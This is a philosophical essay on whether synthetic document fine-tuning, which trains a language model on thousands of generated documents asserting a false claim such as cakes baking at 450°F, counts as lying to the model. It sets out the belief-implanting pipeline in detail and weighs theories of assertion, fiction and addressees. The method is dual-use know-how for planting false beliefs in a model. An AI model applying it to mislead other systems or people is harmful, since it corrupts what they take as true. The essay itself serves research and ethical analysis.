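# Are synthetic training documents assertions addressed to the model being trained?

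## How false training documents are made, and why some call them lies

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) is a method for changing what a language model treats as true. Researchers pick a claim, usually a false one, and have a model write thousands of realistic documents that take the claim for granted. Then they train the model they want to change on those documents, as if they were ordinary web text. In the stock example, researchers generated tens of thousands of documents in which cakes are baked at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. After training on them, the model recommended baking cakes at 450°F.

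Some people call this lying to the model, including the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit, who objected soon after the method came out. The charge is plausible because somebody who knew that 450°F was wrong set out to make the model act as if it were right. But a lie normally involves a speaker who says something to a hearer, and with SDF it is hard to say who the speaker is, or whether there is a hearer. The answer depends largely on how the documents are made and what the training program does with them.

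### From one claim to 40,000 documents

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Given a stretch of text, it outputs a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Developers begin by pretraining it on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. At each position in a document, the training program computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The lower that probability, the larger the loss. The program then calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss, and adjusts each one slightly in that direction. This adjustment is called a weight update, and pretraining consists of a vast number of them. Later training on conversations gives the model its chat persona, the assistant character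 that users talk to. Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model, normally on a much smaller body of text.

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) imitates pretraining. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, April 2025) described the method, building on document generators from two earlier safety papers. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, October 2025) refined it.

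The process starts from a universe context, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the chosen claim is true. In the cake world, professional bakers preheat to 450°F, use frozen butter, and add a quarter cup of vanilla extract to the batter along with olive oil, vinegar and boiling water. Without this detail, different documents would fill the gaps around the false claim in different ways. For example, Slocum and colleagues ask whether the year would be a different length if gravity followed an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law, or whether something would keep it the same. A universe context can settle questions like that in advance.

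The universe context also gives reasons to believe the false claim. Slocum and colleagues print the full context for another of their falsehoods, that financial traders unconsciously set prices by the Fibonacci sequence. To support the claim, its six paragraphs include a named discoverer and a date, an analysis of 14 million trades, a brain-imaging study at Stanford, and a Swiss hedge fund that made better predictions once it took the effect into account.

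Wang and colleagues produce a list of key facts from the universe context. For each key fact, a model lists types of online document that might naturally mention it, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It then expands each type into more specific ideas. For the cakes, one idea might be a cookery school's handout for first-year students, and another might be a trade magazine's feature on why bakery ovens wear out. The model writes several full documents for each idea. Finally, it critiques each document and rewrites it to be more realistic and more consistent with the universe context.

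Wang and colleagues at first credited this revision step with a large improvement. In June 2025 they reported that, because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had never received the universe context, so revision had been repairing unusually bad drafts. With the bug fixed, revision still helps, but less. Slocum and colleagues revise once, and when they tried a second round, it made no difference or did slight harm.

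Each document is about 500 tokens long, and researchers usually generate 40,000 for a single claim, or about 20 million tokens in total. Slocum and colleagues put the cost at about $80 per claim with Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and $16 with a cheaper model from OpenAI. Reading all the documents at one a minute, eight hours a day, would take 83 days, so hardly anyone will do it. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, a later guide, mostly follows the same pipeline, with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing the documents. It advises researchers to generate about five documents, read them closely, correct the universe description and the prompt, and repeat until the output looks right.

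Slocum and colleagues mostly train Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an openly available model from Meta that already has a chat persona. They feed it the documents as plain text and train it to predict each token, as in pretraining. They also tested training on conversations about cakes instead, which can work about as well. To save computation, they train only a small set of added parameters.

Two further adjustments deal with a side effect. A model trained on 40,000 documents about one subject tends to bring that subject up where it isn't relevant. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, a model trained on false documents about a drug called Relyvrio mentions the drug in an answer about careers in healthcare policy. To counter this, they mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages, one for every synthetic document. They also put a short marker at the top of each synthetic document and exclude it from the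 loss. The model therefore isn't trained to produce the marker, but it can learn that text following the marker is likely to be about very hot ovens and that other text isn't. The marker is an arbitrary tag that doesn't indicate that the document is false or that a machine wrote it.

Researchers use SDF to study and reduce the risks of AI, by giving models chosen beliefs about themselves, their circumstances or dangerous subjects.

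### What "belief" means here

All of this is meant to make the model believe that cakes bake at 450°F. Wang and colleagues define belief loosely, as behaving consistently with a claim across a wide range of contexts, and they grant that it is uncertain whether language models have beliefs in any meaningful sense. An implanted belief, then, is a stable pattern in what the model does and in how it represents the claim internally. The term implies nothing about whether the model is conscious.

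Merely repeating the claim doesn't satisfy the definition. Slocum and colleagues run three kinds of test. The first is for generality, meaning whether the model uses the claim when nobody has brought it up. They ask it to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment, a figure that should rise if the ovens run hotter. The second is for robustness, for example by having another model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. The third uses probes, simple classifiers that sort statements into true and false from the model's internal activity alone, to see whether the model represents "cakes bake at 450°F" as true or false.

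SDF often does well on these tests, though less well the more absurd the claim. Slocum and colleagues class the cake claim as an "egregious" falsehood, alongside the claim that Western intelligence made up the Berlin Wall. A model can also pass in one setting and fail in another. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about inverse cube gravity. It used the false law to solve a physics problem, but recognised the law as false when they showed it descriptions of both versions and asked which was more likely to be true. Human beliefs can be inconsistent too, but it would be a mistake to think that the model simply stores a sentence marked as true.

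### What counts as a lie

Wang and colleagues also had misgivings about teaching models false things. Current models, when asked, often express discomfort with it. And if models come to expect routine changes to their beliefs by people, they may stop taking human statements at face value, including the ones people badly need them to accept. This second worry is about trust, which many philosophers think liars abuse.

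No definition of lying is universally accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) calls one traditional: to lie is to make a statement you believe to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it is true. This definition has four conditions, which are easiest to see in an example that doesn't involve computers. Suppose a baker wants a rival's cakes to burn and tells him that cakes bake at 450°F.

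The baker has made a statement, meaning that she has used language to express a proposition. A fake limp or a wedding ring on someone unmarried can mislead people, but neither is a statement. Even jokes, ironic remarks, lines in a play and sentences in a novel count as statements.

Her statement is untruthful because she believes it is false, whether or not it actually is false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by saying that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, but the comrade happens to be there. On the traditional definition, the prisoner lied, and so did our baker, even if 450°F turns out to be a good temperature for baking a cake.

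She also has an addressee, the person she is speaking to. An apprentice listening from the back room may end up just as misinformed, but on this definition she hasn't lied to him.

Last, she intends the rival to believe what she said. Her statement is a lie even if he knows better and ignores her, because a lie doesn't have to deceive anyone.

To assert something is to put it forward as true in a way that makes you answerable for it. A novelist who writes "she slid the cake into a 450°F oven, as every baker does" has stated something about bakers without asserting it, so readers can't hold her responsible if it's false. The traditional definition of lying requires a statement but not an assertion. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this means the novelist would be lying if she didn't believe the line about bakers but meant her readers to believe it. Many philosophers find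 that implausible and want to add assertion as a fifth condition.

Others would drop the intention to deceive from the definition of lying. The philosopher Thomas Carson describes a student who has cheated in an exam and tells the dean that he hasn't. The student knows that the dean knows he cheated, and that the dean never punishes a student who doesn't confess. He isn't trying to fool anybody, yet his denial sounds very much like a lie. Roy Sorensen defines lying simply as asserting what you don't believe. For Carson, the liar also warrants the truth of what he says, meaning that he promises or guarantees it, openly or by implication.

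Deception differs from lying and is in some ways broader. On the traditional account, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that you know or believe to be false. This requires no statement and no addressee. In Kant's example, a man packs his bags as though going on holiday in order to catch a thief. Unlike lying, deception has to succeed, so if the thief isn't fooled, the man has only tried to deceive him.

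### Three questions that are easy to run together

Calling the cake documents "lies to the model" implies at least three things: that somebody asserts their contents, that the assertion is made to the model, and that the practice as a whole is lying, rather than some other kind of deception or no deception at all.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. A food columnist who writes that cakes need 350°F asserts it to her readers, but she isn't necessarily addressing a model that a developer later trains on the column. The man with the packed bags deceives the thief without asserting anything to anyone. So even if nobody asserts what the cake documents say, the researchers could still have deceived the model. They could also have lied to it on the traditional definition, which requires a statement but not an assertion. A critic who argues that they lied to the model because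 they made it believe something false also has to show that somebody said something to it.

Part of the charge is hardly open to dispute. The researchers believe that the claim is false, and they have put this in writing. Wang and colleagues draw up their universe contexts in pairs, one for the false belief they want to insert and one for the true belief they want to overwrite, and they build their tests from the difference. (This is a fact about the claims they chose and not about the method. Slocum and colleagues ran the same pipeline on twenty true facts for comparison.)

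The researchers also intend the model to end up with the false belief. They revise the documents and compare variants of the pipeline to achieve this, and they judge their success by how firmly the belief holds. They are aiming for the closest thing to a belief that a model can have, and they count mere parroting as a failure. "Belief" may be the wrong word, but it is still a weak defence to say that models have no beliefs and so the researchers can intend only a change in behaviour.

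The remaining dispute is whether anyone has spoken to the model. The baker clearly spoke to her rival, who was standing in front of her. With SDF, a researcher supplied a description of an imaginary world, a model turned it into 40,000 documents with no particular author, and a program used them to adjust the weights of the model being trained. Anyone who calls this a lie has to identify a statement somewhere in that process (or, on the rival definitions, an assertion or a warrant) and show that it was addressed to the model being trained.

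## Who, if anyone, states what the documents say

One document in the cake corpus might be a newspaper article headed "Your oven is too cold", in which its food correspondent, Maureen Pratt, spends a morning in a bakery and reports that professional bakers preheat to 450°F. Pratt, the bakery and the newspaper are all invented. A model wrote the article at researchers' request, and the researchers then trained a second model on it. The sentence about professional bakers can be a lie only if someone told it.

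Philosophers haven't settled how much a person has to do to count as telling it. As Jessica Pepp notes in *Truth Serum, Liar Serum*, there are many notions of saying, stating and asserting, and it is an open question which of them a lie requires. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan proposed a fairly undemanding one in 1977. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it in its entry on lying, a person x states that p to a person y if:

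1. x believes that some expression in some language has, as one of its standard uses, expressing the proposition p; and
2. x utters that expression, intending y to believe that x meant to use it in that standard way.

These conditions don't require x to believe p or to want y to believe it. They are a good place to start because they are easy to meet, and anyone who doesn't meet them probably hasn't lied even on the traditional definition.

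### The journalist, the model and the researchers

Maureen Pratt doesn't exist, so she has no beliefs or intentions and can't assert anything. Synthetic documents are full of invented people like her, and it is easy to read the documents as if someone were talking. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model on documents about thousands of different falsehoods. In one of the documents, an unnamed writer expresses grief that nobody felt over the supposed disappearance of Jupiter's Great Red Spot: "Textbooks now say 'was.' That still stings."

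The model that wrote the article (the generator) is a better candidate for stating what the article says. It handles English well enough to count as believing, in the loose sense researchers use for models, that the sentence about bakers expresses a proposition about bakers. Whether it intends anything is more doubtful. If it does, it presumably intends whoever ordered the article to take the words in their ordinary sense, so on Chisholm and Feehan's definition it has stated to the researchers that professional bakers preheat to 450°F. This result is odd, but hardly a serious problem. The researchers gave the generator this claim, and nobody expects them to believe it.

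The generator may not disbelieve what it writes. A prompt printed in *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) gives the generator a statement labelled as a fact and tells it to write a realistic document that mentions the statement "either directly or indirectly". A capable model can tell that a false claim about cakes is false. But Slocum and colleagues also implant false versions of recent news, for example that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. A generator whose training data ends before that date can't tell that this claim is false.

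The researchers do know that the claim is false, but they didn't write the sentence, and with 40,000 documents they have probably never seen it. Chisholm and Feehan's second clause would also require them to intend the trained model to believe that the researchers meant the words in the ordinary way. They don't intend this, and would rather the model didn't think about them at all. Sutradhar and Roger, for example, run a final check that discards any document containing a string that would reveal that the corpus is synthetic.

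Someone who writes an anonymous letter still states something, and the recipient can believe that the writer meant it without knowing who the writer is. So perhaps the trained model only has to believe that whoever wrote the article meant it. But the generator wrote the article, not the researchers, so the candidate speaker would again be the generator.

Pepp describes untruthfulness, the basis of lying, as "a kind of conflict between one's thinking and one's speech". With SDF, the thinking and the speech belong to different parties. The researchers disbelieve a sentence that was written by the generator, which may or may not disbelieve it too. Similarly, a company's press officer may draft a reassuring announcement in good faith, and a chief executive who knows it is false may approve it. People will reasonably say that the company lied, because it put its name to the announcement, but the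 researchers haven't put their names to Maureen Pratt's article.

### Who stands behind the words

In his essay "Footing" (1979), the sociologist Erving Goffman split the speaker into three roles that can describe cases like this. The animator produces the sounds or the marks on the page. The author chooses the sentiments and the words. The principal is the one whose position the words establish and who is committed to them. In ordinary talk, one person fills all three roles. When a president reads out a speech that an aide wrote, the aide is the author, and the president is the animator and the principal.

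The generator is the animator of the cake article and also fills most of the author's role. The researchers share in the authorship because they chose the claim, but their share can be very small. In Sutradhar and Roger's pipeline, the researchers decided what kinds of falsehood they wanted and left the rest to models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made up a bank of 10,280 falsehoods across 31 subjects, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the universe contexts, and Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the documents.

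No real person is the principal. The article presents Maureen Pratt and her newspaper as committed to 450°F, but neither exists. The researchers aren't committed to it, since they say in their papers that it is false. An assertion requires someone who can sensibly be asked to defend it. A member of the public who followed the article and burned a cake could blame the researchers for leaving it where she could find it, but she couldn't sensibly ask them to defend the claim.

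### Fiction to order

A sentence can look exactly like an assertion without being one. The logician Gottlob Frege explained this by separating a sentence's content from its assertoric force, which distinguishes asserting the content from merely expressing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* gives the example "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street." Anyone who asserts this says the words "it is raining" without asserting that it is raining. Similarly, a home baker who says "if cakes need 450°F, my oven is too cold" expresses the false claim that cakes need 450°F but leaves open whether it's true.

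Maureen Pratt's sentence stands on its own rather than inside a conditional, and it is in the indicative mood, which usually marks an assertion. But no form of words can guarantee that a speaker is asserting something. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined an actor in a play about a fire who notices that the theatre really is burning. He shouts "Fire!" and adds that he means it, but this doesn't help, because those words could also be his lines.

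An editing step in Sutradhar and Roger's pipeline removes hedging, commentary about the document and any allusion to the true fact. This makes the documents sound more confident, but it doesn't show that anyone is asserting their content, since an actor can sound as confident as a witness. The *Assertion* entry makes a related point about the popular idea that to assert something is to present it as true. An obsolete label on a bottle still presents something as true in a weak sense, even though nobody now means it to apply.

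In "The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse" (1975), John Searle compared a report in the *New York Times* with the opening of a novel by Iris Murdoch. The reporter commits herself to the truth of what she writes, and must believe it and be able to supply evidence for it. Murdoch has none of these obligations. According to Searle, she pretends to make assertions, without trying to fool anybody, under conventions that suspend the usual rules. An author can also pretend to be someone else making assertions, as Conan Doyle does with Dr Watson. Searle held that the author's stance towards a text makes it fiction, and that nothing in its wording does.

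By this account, the generator has written a very short story in the form of a newspaper article, and Maureen Pratt narrates it as Watson narrates the Sherlock Holmes stories. Some researchers also use the language of fiction. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which uses SDF to get a model to output a chosen marker, calls the world in its universe context "a fictional context".

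Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *A Fictional Q&A Dataset for Studying Memorization and Knowledge Acquisition*, used a very similar pipeline to study how models memorise facts. They had GPT-4o write short premises about invented events, expand each into an outline of people and places, and turn the outlines into news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and social media feeds. They call the results "fictions". They avoided science fiction and fantasy so that the texts would resemble ordinary web pages. They mixed the texts into training data at a rate of 5%, and models trained on the mixture got better at answering questions about the invented events.

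It would be strange to accuse GPT-4o of lying there, and Maureen Pratt's article came about in much the same way. But the researchers had different purposes. Kirchenbauer and colleagues made up their people and events so that the "facts" wouldn't interact with anything the models already knew, whereas the cake researchers wanted to replace a true belief with a false one.

The fiction argument is therefore a good defence of the generator but a weaker defence of the researchers. Murdoch isn't trying to fool anyone, and her readers know they have bought a novel. The researchers know they asked for a story, but the model they train gets the article with nothing to mark it as fiction.

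### Forgers and ghostwriters

So a critic can drop the case against the generator and accuse the researchers directly. Someone who publishes a ghostwritten memoir as her own can lie in it without having written a word, because publishing it that way makes its claims hers. A forger can't excuse a fake will by calling it creative writing. On this argument, using a text as genuine is what counts.

The critic is right that a liar needn't be the author. But the memoirist becomes the principal, Goffman's third role, by putting her name on the cover, while the forger stays hidden and makes a dead man the principal. The researchers are much more like the forger, or strictly speaking like someone who orders a forgery.

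Does a forger state what the forgery says? Suppose the baker who wants her rival's cakes to burn this time types up a fake page from a trade magazine that recommends 450°F. If she hands it to him and says "you should see this", she has vouched for the page to some extent, and he could fairly complain later that she had passed it off as genuine. Suppose instead that she leaves it on his doormat. He reads it, trusts the magazine, and never learns that she was involved.

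That looks more like planting evidence. In "Meaning" (1957), the philosopher Paul Grice described someone who leaves another man's handkerchief near a murder scene so that the detective will suspect that man. The person who planted it wants the detective to believe something but hasn't told the detective anything.

A magazine page differs from a handkerchief because the rival has to read and understand it, and the baker chose the words for their ordinary meaning. If an anonymous letter writer can state things, the baker seems to have stated what the page says. The researchers are further from their text than she is from hers. Their case resembles the doormat example, except that a model wrote the pages. They placed these pages among real web pages, without a covering note saying that the articles came from newspapers.

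Some evidence also suggests that the documents don't work the way forgeries do. A forged letter usually succeeds because the reader trusts its supposed writer. Slocum and colleagues had Claude rewrite a finished corpus in several ways. One version cited well-known, credible people and institutions, another cited believable invented ones, and a third cited none. These differences did not affect how firmly the model believed the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but that rewrite often made the documents more generic too, so the cause is unclear.

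Another experiment began with poor documents that contradicted the universe context, reinforced it only vaguely, and still had placeholders like "[Name Here]" in the text. Claude then revised the documents with different improvements in mind. Making them more consistent with the universe context, or more direct about it, helped a lot, while making them more realistic helped much less. This suggests that the documents' effect doesn't rely on the model trusting the people who supposedly wrote them.

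These results support only a limited conclusion, because the form of the documents has some effect. Slocum and colleagues found that realistic documents implant a claim better than plain explanatory text does, and they cite earlier work suggesting that models can learn to trust reliable-looking sources over others. But if the researchers are using Maureen Pratt's word to vouch for 450°F, it is strange that the model believes the claim just as firmly when no one like her vouches for it. "Planting" describes what the researchers do better than "stating" does, though planting a claim may still be deceptive.

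### Documents that never state the claim

Maureen Pratt at least reports the false claim outright, but many documents don't. Sutradhar and Roger have the generator state each falsehood explicitly, assume it as background, mention it in passing, or elaborate on it with supporting detail.

A trade magazine's feature on why bakery ovens wear out might contain the sentence "Running an oven at the 450°F that cakes require shortens the life of its door seals." The writer is making a claim about door seals and presupposes, or takes for granted, that cakes require 450°F.

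The usual test for a presupposition is to negate the sentence and see what it still implies. "Running an oven at the 450°F that cakes require doesn't shorten the life of its seals" still implies that cakes require 450°F. The test goes back to Frege, who used the sentence "Kepler died in misery". If this asserted that Kepler existed, then its denial would be that either Kepler didn't die in misery or there was no Kepler. Frege thought that was absurd, and concluded that both the sentence and its denial presuppose Kepler's existence.

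With an implicature, the reader has to infer more. A document might say, "The sponges came out pale, and it turned out that the oven had only reached 350°F." Strictly, these words don't express the claim that 350°F is too cool for a cake. The reader infers it by assuming that the writer wouldn't have mentioned the temperature unless it explained the pale sponges. Grice, who developed the theory of implicature, thought that conversation depends on assumptions like this one. The writer can also withdraw the suggestion by adding that the real trouble was the flour.

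A cooking school's handout may contain no relevant statements. "Preheat the oven to 450°F" is an instruction, and on the usual view, someone who gives an instruction isn't stating anything and so can't be lying.

Philosophers still disagree about whether anyone can lie by presupposing. Chisholm and Feehan hold that a beggar with no children who says "All my children need medical attention" isn't lying, because he believes that what he says is neither true nor false, and a liar has to believe that what he says is false. Frederick Siegler had taken a different view. By Chisholm and Feehan's reasoning, the sentence about door seals wouldn't be a lie either, since there is no such thing as the 450°F that cakes require. J. L. Austin, who founded speech act theory, went further, holding that an assertion is void when the thing it refers to doesn't exist, much as a legal procedure is void when someone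 uses the wrong formula.

More recently, Andreas Stokke has argued that people can mislead with presuppositions but can't lie with them. For Stokke, a lie has to be an assertion, and to assert something is to say it and thereby propose adding it to the common ground. The common ground is what everyone in the conversation accepts, and accepts that everyone accepts. Someone who presupposes something treats it as already part of the common ground.

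Emanuel Viebahn disagrees, in "Lying with Presuppositions" (2020) and later work. People often use presuppositions to pass on news. A colleague who says that she has to collect her sister from the airport lets you know that she has a sister. If she doesn't have one, she can't excuse herself by saying that she was only talking about the airport. Viebahn therefore defines lying in terms of commitment, which means taking responsibility for a claim, and holds that speakers can commit themselves to what they presuppose.

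Viebahn and three colleagues found in a 2021 study that ordinary speakers call a question a lie if the asker uses it to convey a presupposition they believe is false. The speakers judged some instructions the same way. Surveys can't settle what a lie is, but these findings are evidence against Stokke's view if the aim is to capture what people mean by the word.

The critic has a harder case to make about implicature. Jörg Meibauer counts a truthful statement with a false implicature as a lie, but the traditional definition of lying doesn't. Elizabeth Fricker argues more generally that an utterance isn't an assertion if the hearer can't fully determine what the speaker means by it or with what force, although several philosophers have objected.

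### What is left of the corpus

The best candidates for assertion are the news reports, textbook passages, encyclopedia entries and academic papers that give 450°F in a plain indicative sentence. Passing mentions often qualify too. A travel writer who refers to "cakes, which bake at 450°F" has stated the claim, though in a subordinate clause. Recipes, oven manuals and features on door seals don't qualify if they only assume the claim, unless Viebahn is right, and pieces that hint at it don't qualify unless Meibauer is right.

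Most documents in a typical corpus probably state the intended belief outright at least once. A 500-token document has room for such a statement, and researchers have good reason to ask for one because directness strengthens the implanted belief. But being explicit doesn't give a document a principal, someone committed to what it says. The only party that arguably stated the document's contents is the model that generated it, and it stated them to the people who requested the document.

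## Whether a model in training can be an addressee

Even if somebody did state the claim about ovens in Maureen Pratt's article, on the traditional definition of lying they lied to the model only if they stated it to the model. The generator wrote the article for researchers, in words meant for newspaper readers who bake at home. The model trained on it belongs to neither group, yet it is the only party the researchers hope will believe the 450°F figure.

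### Waxworks, goldfish and robots

According to James Mahon's entry on lying in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the addressee condition requires a liar to make her statement to someone she believes is a person who can understand it and form beliefs based on it. The condition depends on the speaker's belief, so someone who mistakes a waxwork for a security guard and gives it a false name has lied to it. But if she tells a falsehood in Hungarian to a man she thinks speaks only English, she hasn't lied to him, even if he understands Hungarian.

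It follows that nobody can lie to what they believe is an infant or a non-person. Mahon's examples of non-persons are "goldfish, dogs, robots". The 2008 version of the entry listed only dogs and goldfish, on the ground that they can't understand statements, and the 2015 revision added robots. Which part of the condition is essential hardly matters for a goldfish, which fails every part, but it matters for a language model, because such a system might understand statements without being a person.

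A person can also lie to other people through a machine. For example, someone who types false answers into a bank's cash machine can lie to the people who run the bank. SDF doesn't fit this case because the researchers aren't trying to deceive any person through the model.

Some philosophers think the condition is too strict. Chisholm and Feehan imagine a householder who wakes in the night, wonders if there are burglars below, and shouts "I'm bringing my rifle down there", although he has no rifle. If there were no burglars, he spoke to nobody, but it would be strange if whether he lied depended on that.

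A householder who shouts a falsehood down the stairs to a possible burglar doesn't know whether anyone is there. Many researchers are similarly unsure whether a model is the kind of thing that can be lied to, and a critic could say that this uncertainty doesn't excuse telling it falsehoods. The comparison is limited, because the householder is talking to the burglar, if there is one, while the researchers may not be talking to the model. The example suggests that a speaker can lie without being sure that he has an addressee, as long as he directs his words at whoever might be there.

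Paul Griffiths and Warren Shibles go further and hold that a lie needs no addressee. Shibles defines lying as "conscious expression of other than what we believe". By this definition, a baker alone in her kitchen lies if she says aloud that cakes need 450°F while believing otherwise. A researcher who types the claim into a universe context without believing it seems to lie too, even before any model is trained. The definition makes it much easier to show that the researchers lied, but it doesn't help show that they lied to the model, since an untruth in a forgotten file would be just as much a lie.

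### When the listener is a machine

In 1977, Chisholm and Feehan also thought it might be possible to lie to an animal or a "computing machine". Lawmakers have since faced a similar question about fraud. In English law, someone commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation in order to gain something or cause someone else a loss. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, found it unclear whether anyone can make a representation to a machine, for example by entering a stolen PIN at a shop's card machine, but it thought no special provision was needed.

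In the *Fraud Act 2006*, Parliament provided that a representation may count as made if someone submits it to "any system or device designed to receive, convey or respond to communications". The official notes explain that it would be artificial to treat a card machine differently from older cases, such as a false statement that is posted but never reaches a human being.

Parliament didn't have to conclude that card machines understand anything, because the law protects people who stand to lose money. The provision shows that "making a false representation to a machine" can be a workable idea, but it covers systems that handle communications, such as a card machine that prompts for a number and responds to the one entered. A training program takes in text and adjusts weights, whoever the text was for.

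Chatbots are closer to a model in training. The ethicist Dominic Wilkinson, in *What's wrong with lying to a chatbot?*, considers a patient on a hospital waiting list whose symptoms haven't changed. A chatbot asks whether they have got worse, and the patient is tempted to say yes to move up the list. Wilkinson describes an experiment in which people tossed a coin and reported the number of heads, with more money for higher numbers. They cheated three times as often when they reported to a machine rather than a person.

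Wilkinson thinks that lying to the chatbot may well be wrong, mainly because another patient loses a place in the queue. But Wilkinson is unsure whether anyone can deceive or wrong a chatbot, since chatbots lack "a mind or ability to reason". It is hard to maintain that current models can't reason. Whether they have minds is disputed, but besides personhood, the addressee condition mentions only understanding and forming beliefs.

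In Philosophy Talk's *Puzzle 3*, a murderous government sends a robot door to door to ask whether anyone unregistered lives there. You are hiding a family in the attic. If you say no, the robot moves on and reports nothing to its controllers, so no human ever receives your answer. Kant is supposed to have held that lying is always wrong, because it uses another person's reason merely as a means, but the robot isn't a person.

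The blogger put the case to three Kant scholars and reported their replies in *Kant on Lying to Robots, Part II* (2020). All three said that Kant did not count every falsehood as a lie. He reserved the word for falsehoods that dishonour something of moral importance, such as the speaker's duty to herself. None gave a clear verdict on the robot. The blogger concluded that Kant would probably allow the falsehood, but admitted that having to lie to a robot would feel degrading.

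The difficulty in these examples is whether a falsehood told to a machine can be a lie, given what the machine is. The patient is clearly replying to the chatbot, and you are clearly replying to the robot. Even someone who thinks no one is there to receive the reply can accept this. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) treats conversations with chatbots as a kind of make-believe. A patient who is only pretending to talk to someone still gives the chatbot the role of listener, whereas Maureen Pratt's article doesn't give the model any role.

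How far the rule that robots can't be lied to still holds depends on the reason for it. If robots are on the list because they can't understand statements or form beliefs from them, a capable language model probably shouldn't be there. It can, for example, use the 450°F claim to estimate a bakery's repair bills. "Belief" here means only a stable pattern. The philosopher David Chalmers gives a similarly modest account of what he calls quasi-belief in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as believing something, according to the definition quoted in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025).

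Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map has a quasi-belief about how big the flat is. It would still fail the addressee condition, because it didn't get that quasi-belief by understanding a sentence, whereas a language model can get its quasi-beliefs from sentences.

If robots are on the list because they aren't persons, even an AI that understands everything might belong on it. Philosophers disagree about what makes something a person, and better scores on tests of understanding won't resolve that disagreement.

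Making the speaker's belief decisive also has an awkward consequence. Imagine two researchers who run the same cake documents through the same program. One thinks that models understand language, and the other thinks they only shuffle symbols. If the other conditions for lying were met, the first could be lying to the model and the second couldn't, just as only someone who mistakes the waxwork for a person can lie to it. A critic who wants to condemn the whole practice would do better to rely on what models can actually do, but would then no longer be using Mahon's condition.

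### The man on the wiretap

Even a listener who is plainly a person may not be the one addressed. Suppose that Mickey phones Danny and says, "The pick-up is at midnight tomorrow." The FBI has tapped the line. The political philosopher Glen Newey distinguished four ways in which a third party can hear such a remark, and they differ in who knows what:

- **Eavesdropping.** Neither Mickey nor Danny knows about the tap.
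- **Kibitzing.** Both men know that the agents are listening, and the agents know that they know, but Mickey's words are only for Danny. (A kibitzer is someone who looks on at a card game.)
- **Disclosure.** This is like kibitzing, except that Mickey's words are meant for the agents too.
- **Bogus disclosure.** Mickey's words are meant for the agents, and both men know about the tap, but the agents don't realise that they know.

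The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry illustrates disclosure with the film *Capricorn One* (1978), in which NASA fakes a Mars landing. An astronaut who is supposedly in space speaks to his wife on a broadcast that his NASA handlers are monitoring. He asks her to tell their son that they will go to Yosemite again, like last summer. His wife knows they went somewhere else. Some philosophers would say he lied to his handlers, although he was talking to his wife.

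If Mickey wants the agents to wait at the wrong time, the wiretap is a case of bogus disclosure. He has tried to deceive the agents, but on the traditional definition he hasn't lied to them, since he was speaking to Danny. He hasn't lied to Danny either, if Danny knows about the trick.

The cake article is closer to bogus disclosure than to the other three. Its words are for one audience, but the researchers know that the model will receive them and want it to be deceived. The model isn't told this. It isn't an eavesdropper in Newey's sense, because the researchers know it is there and built the corpus for it.

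But nobody corresponds to Danny here, because the newspaper has no readers who receive the article while the model listens in. The 2008 entry has an example that fits better. A man who knows someone is eavesdropping picks up a telephone, pretends to be talking to somebody, and says that the pick-up is at six o'clock. According to the entry, he is trying to deceive the eavesdropper but isn't lying, because he has made his statement to no one.

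This distinction matches a difference in what the victims can complain about. The FBI agents can't say to Mickey, "You told us midnight." They relied on their own cleverness in tapping the phone, and on the assumption that he had no reason to mislead Danny. Chisholm and Feehan build this difference into their definition of lying, which requires the liar to believe that the hearer is justified in thinking the liar wants to influence the hearer's beliefs. Mickey's trick depends on the agents not thinking that he wants to influence theirs.

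Newey's own definition of lying would remove this obstacle for the critic. He counts it as lying to make an untruthful statement "in the believed hearing of another person" with the intention of giving that person a false belief. By this definition, Mickey and the man with the dead telephone both lied. The researchers would have lied too, if the model counts as a person who hears and if they themselves stated the article's claims. Mickey clearly met the second condition, because he spoke the words himself.

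An example from the Canadian education writer Stephen Downes falls between the wiretap and the cake documents. Suppose governments use an AI system to evaluate job applications, and you know the system collects text from your website. You post something false there so that the system won't recommend your enemy for a job. Your website has human visitors, and you have lied to them. Whether you have also lied to the AI system depends on whether it counts as a visitor or as an eavesdropper. If you put the falsehood on a page that no human would ever open, the case closely resembles SDF.

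### An audience of one

People can lie to readers they know nothing about. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry counts false newspaper reports, television commercials and e-mails to a whole mailing list as lies to a general audience. A real newspaper that printed "Your oven is too cold", knowing this was false, would be lying to all its readers, even those who don't have an oven.

So a critic can argue that the model is the article's audience, even if its wording suggests an audience of home bakers. The notes to the *Fraud Act* discuss "phishing", in which a fraudster e-mails large groups of people, falsely claiming to be from a financial institution. The e-mail may be worded for the institution's customers, but many recipients will have no account there. It would be odd to tell one of them that the fraudster wasn't addressing him, since the e-mail came to his inbox. If delivery can make someone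 an addressee, there is a good case that the model is one, because the researchers gave the article to nobody else.

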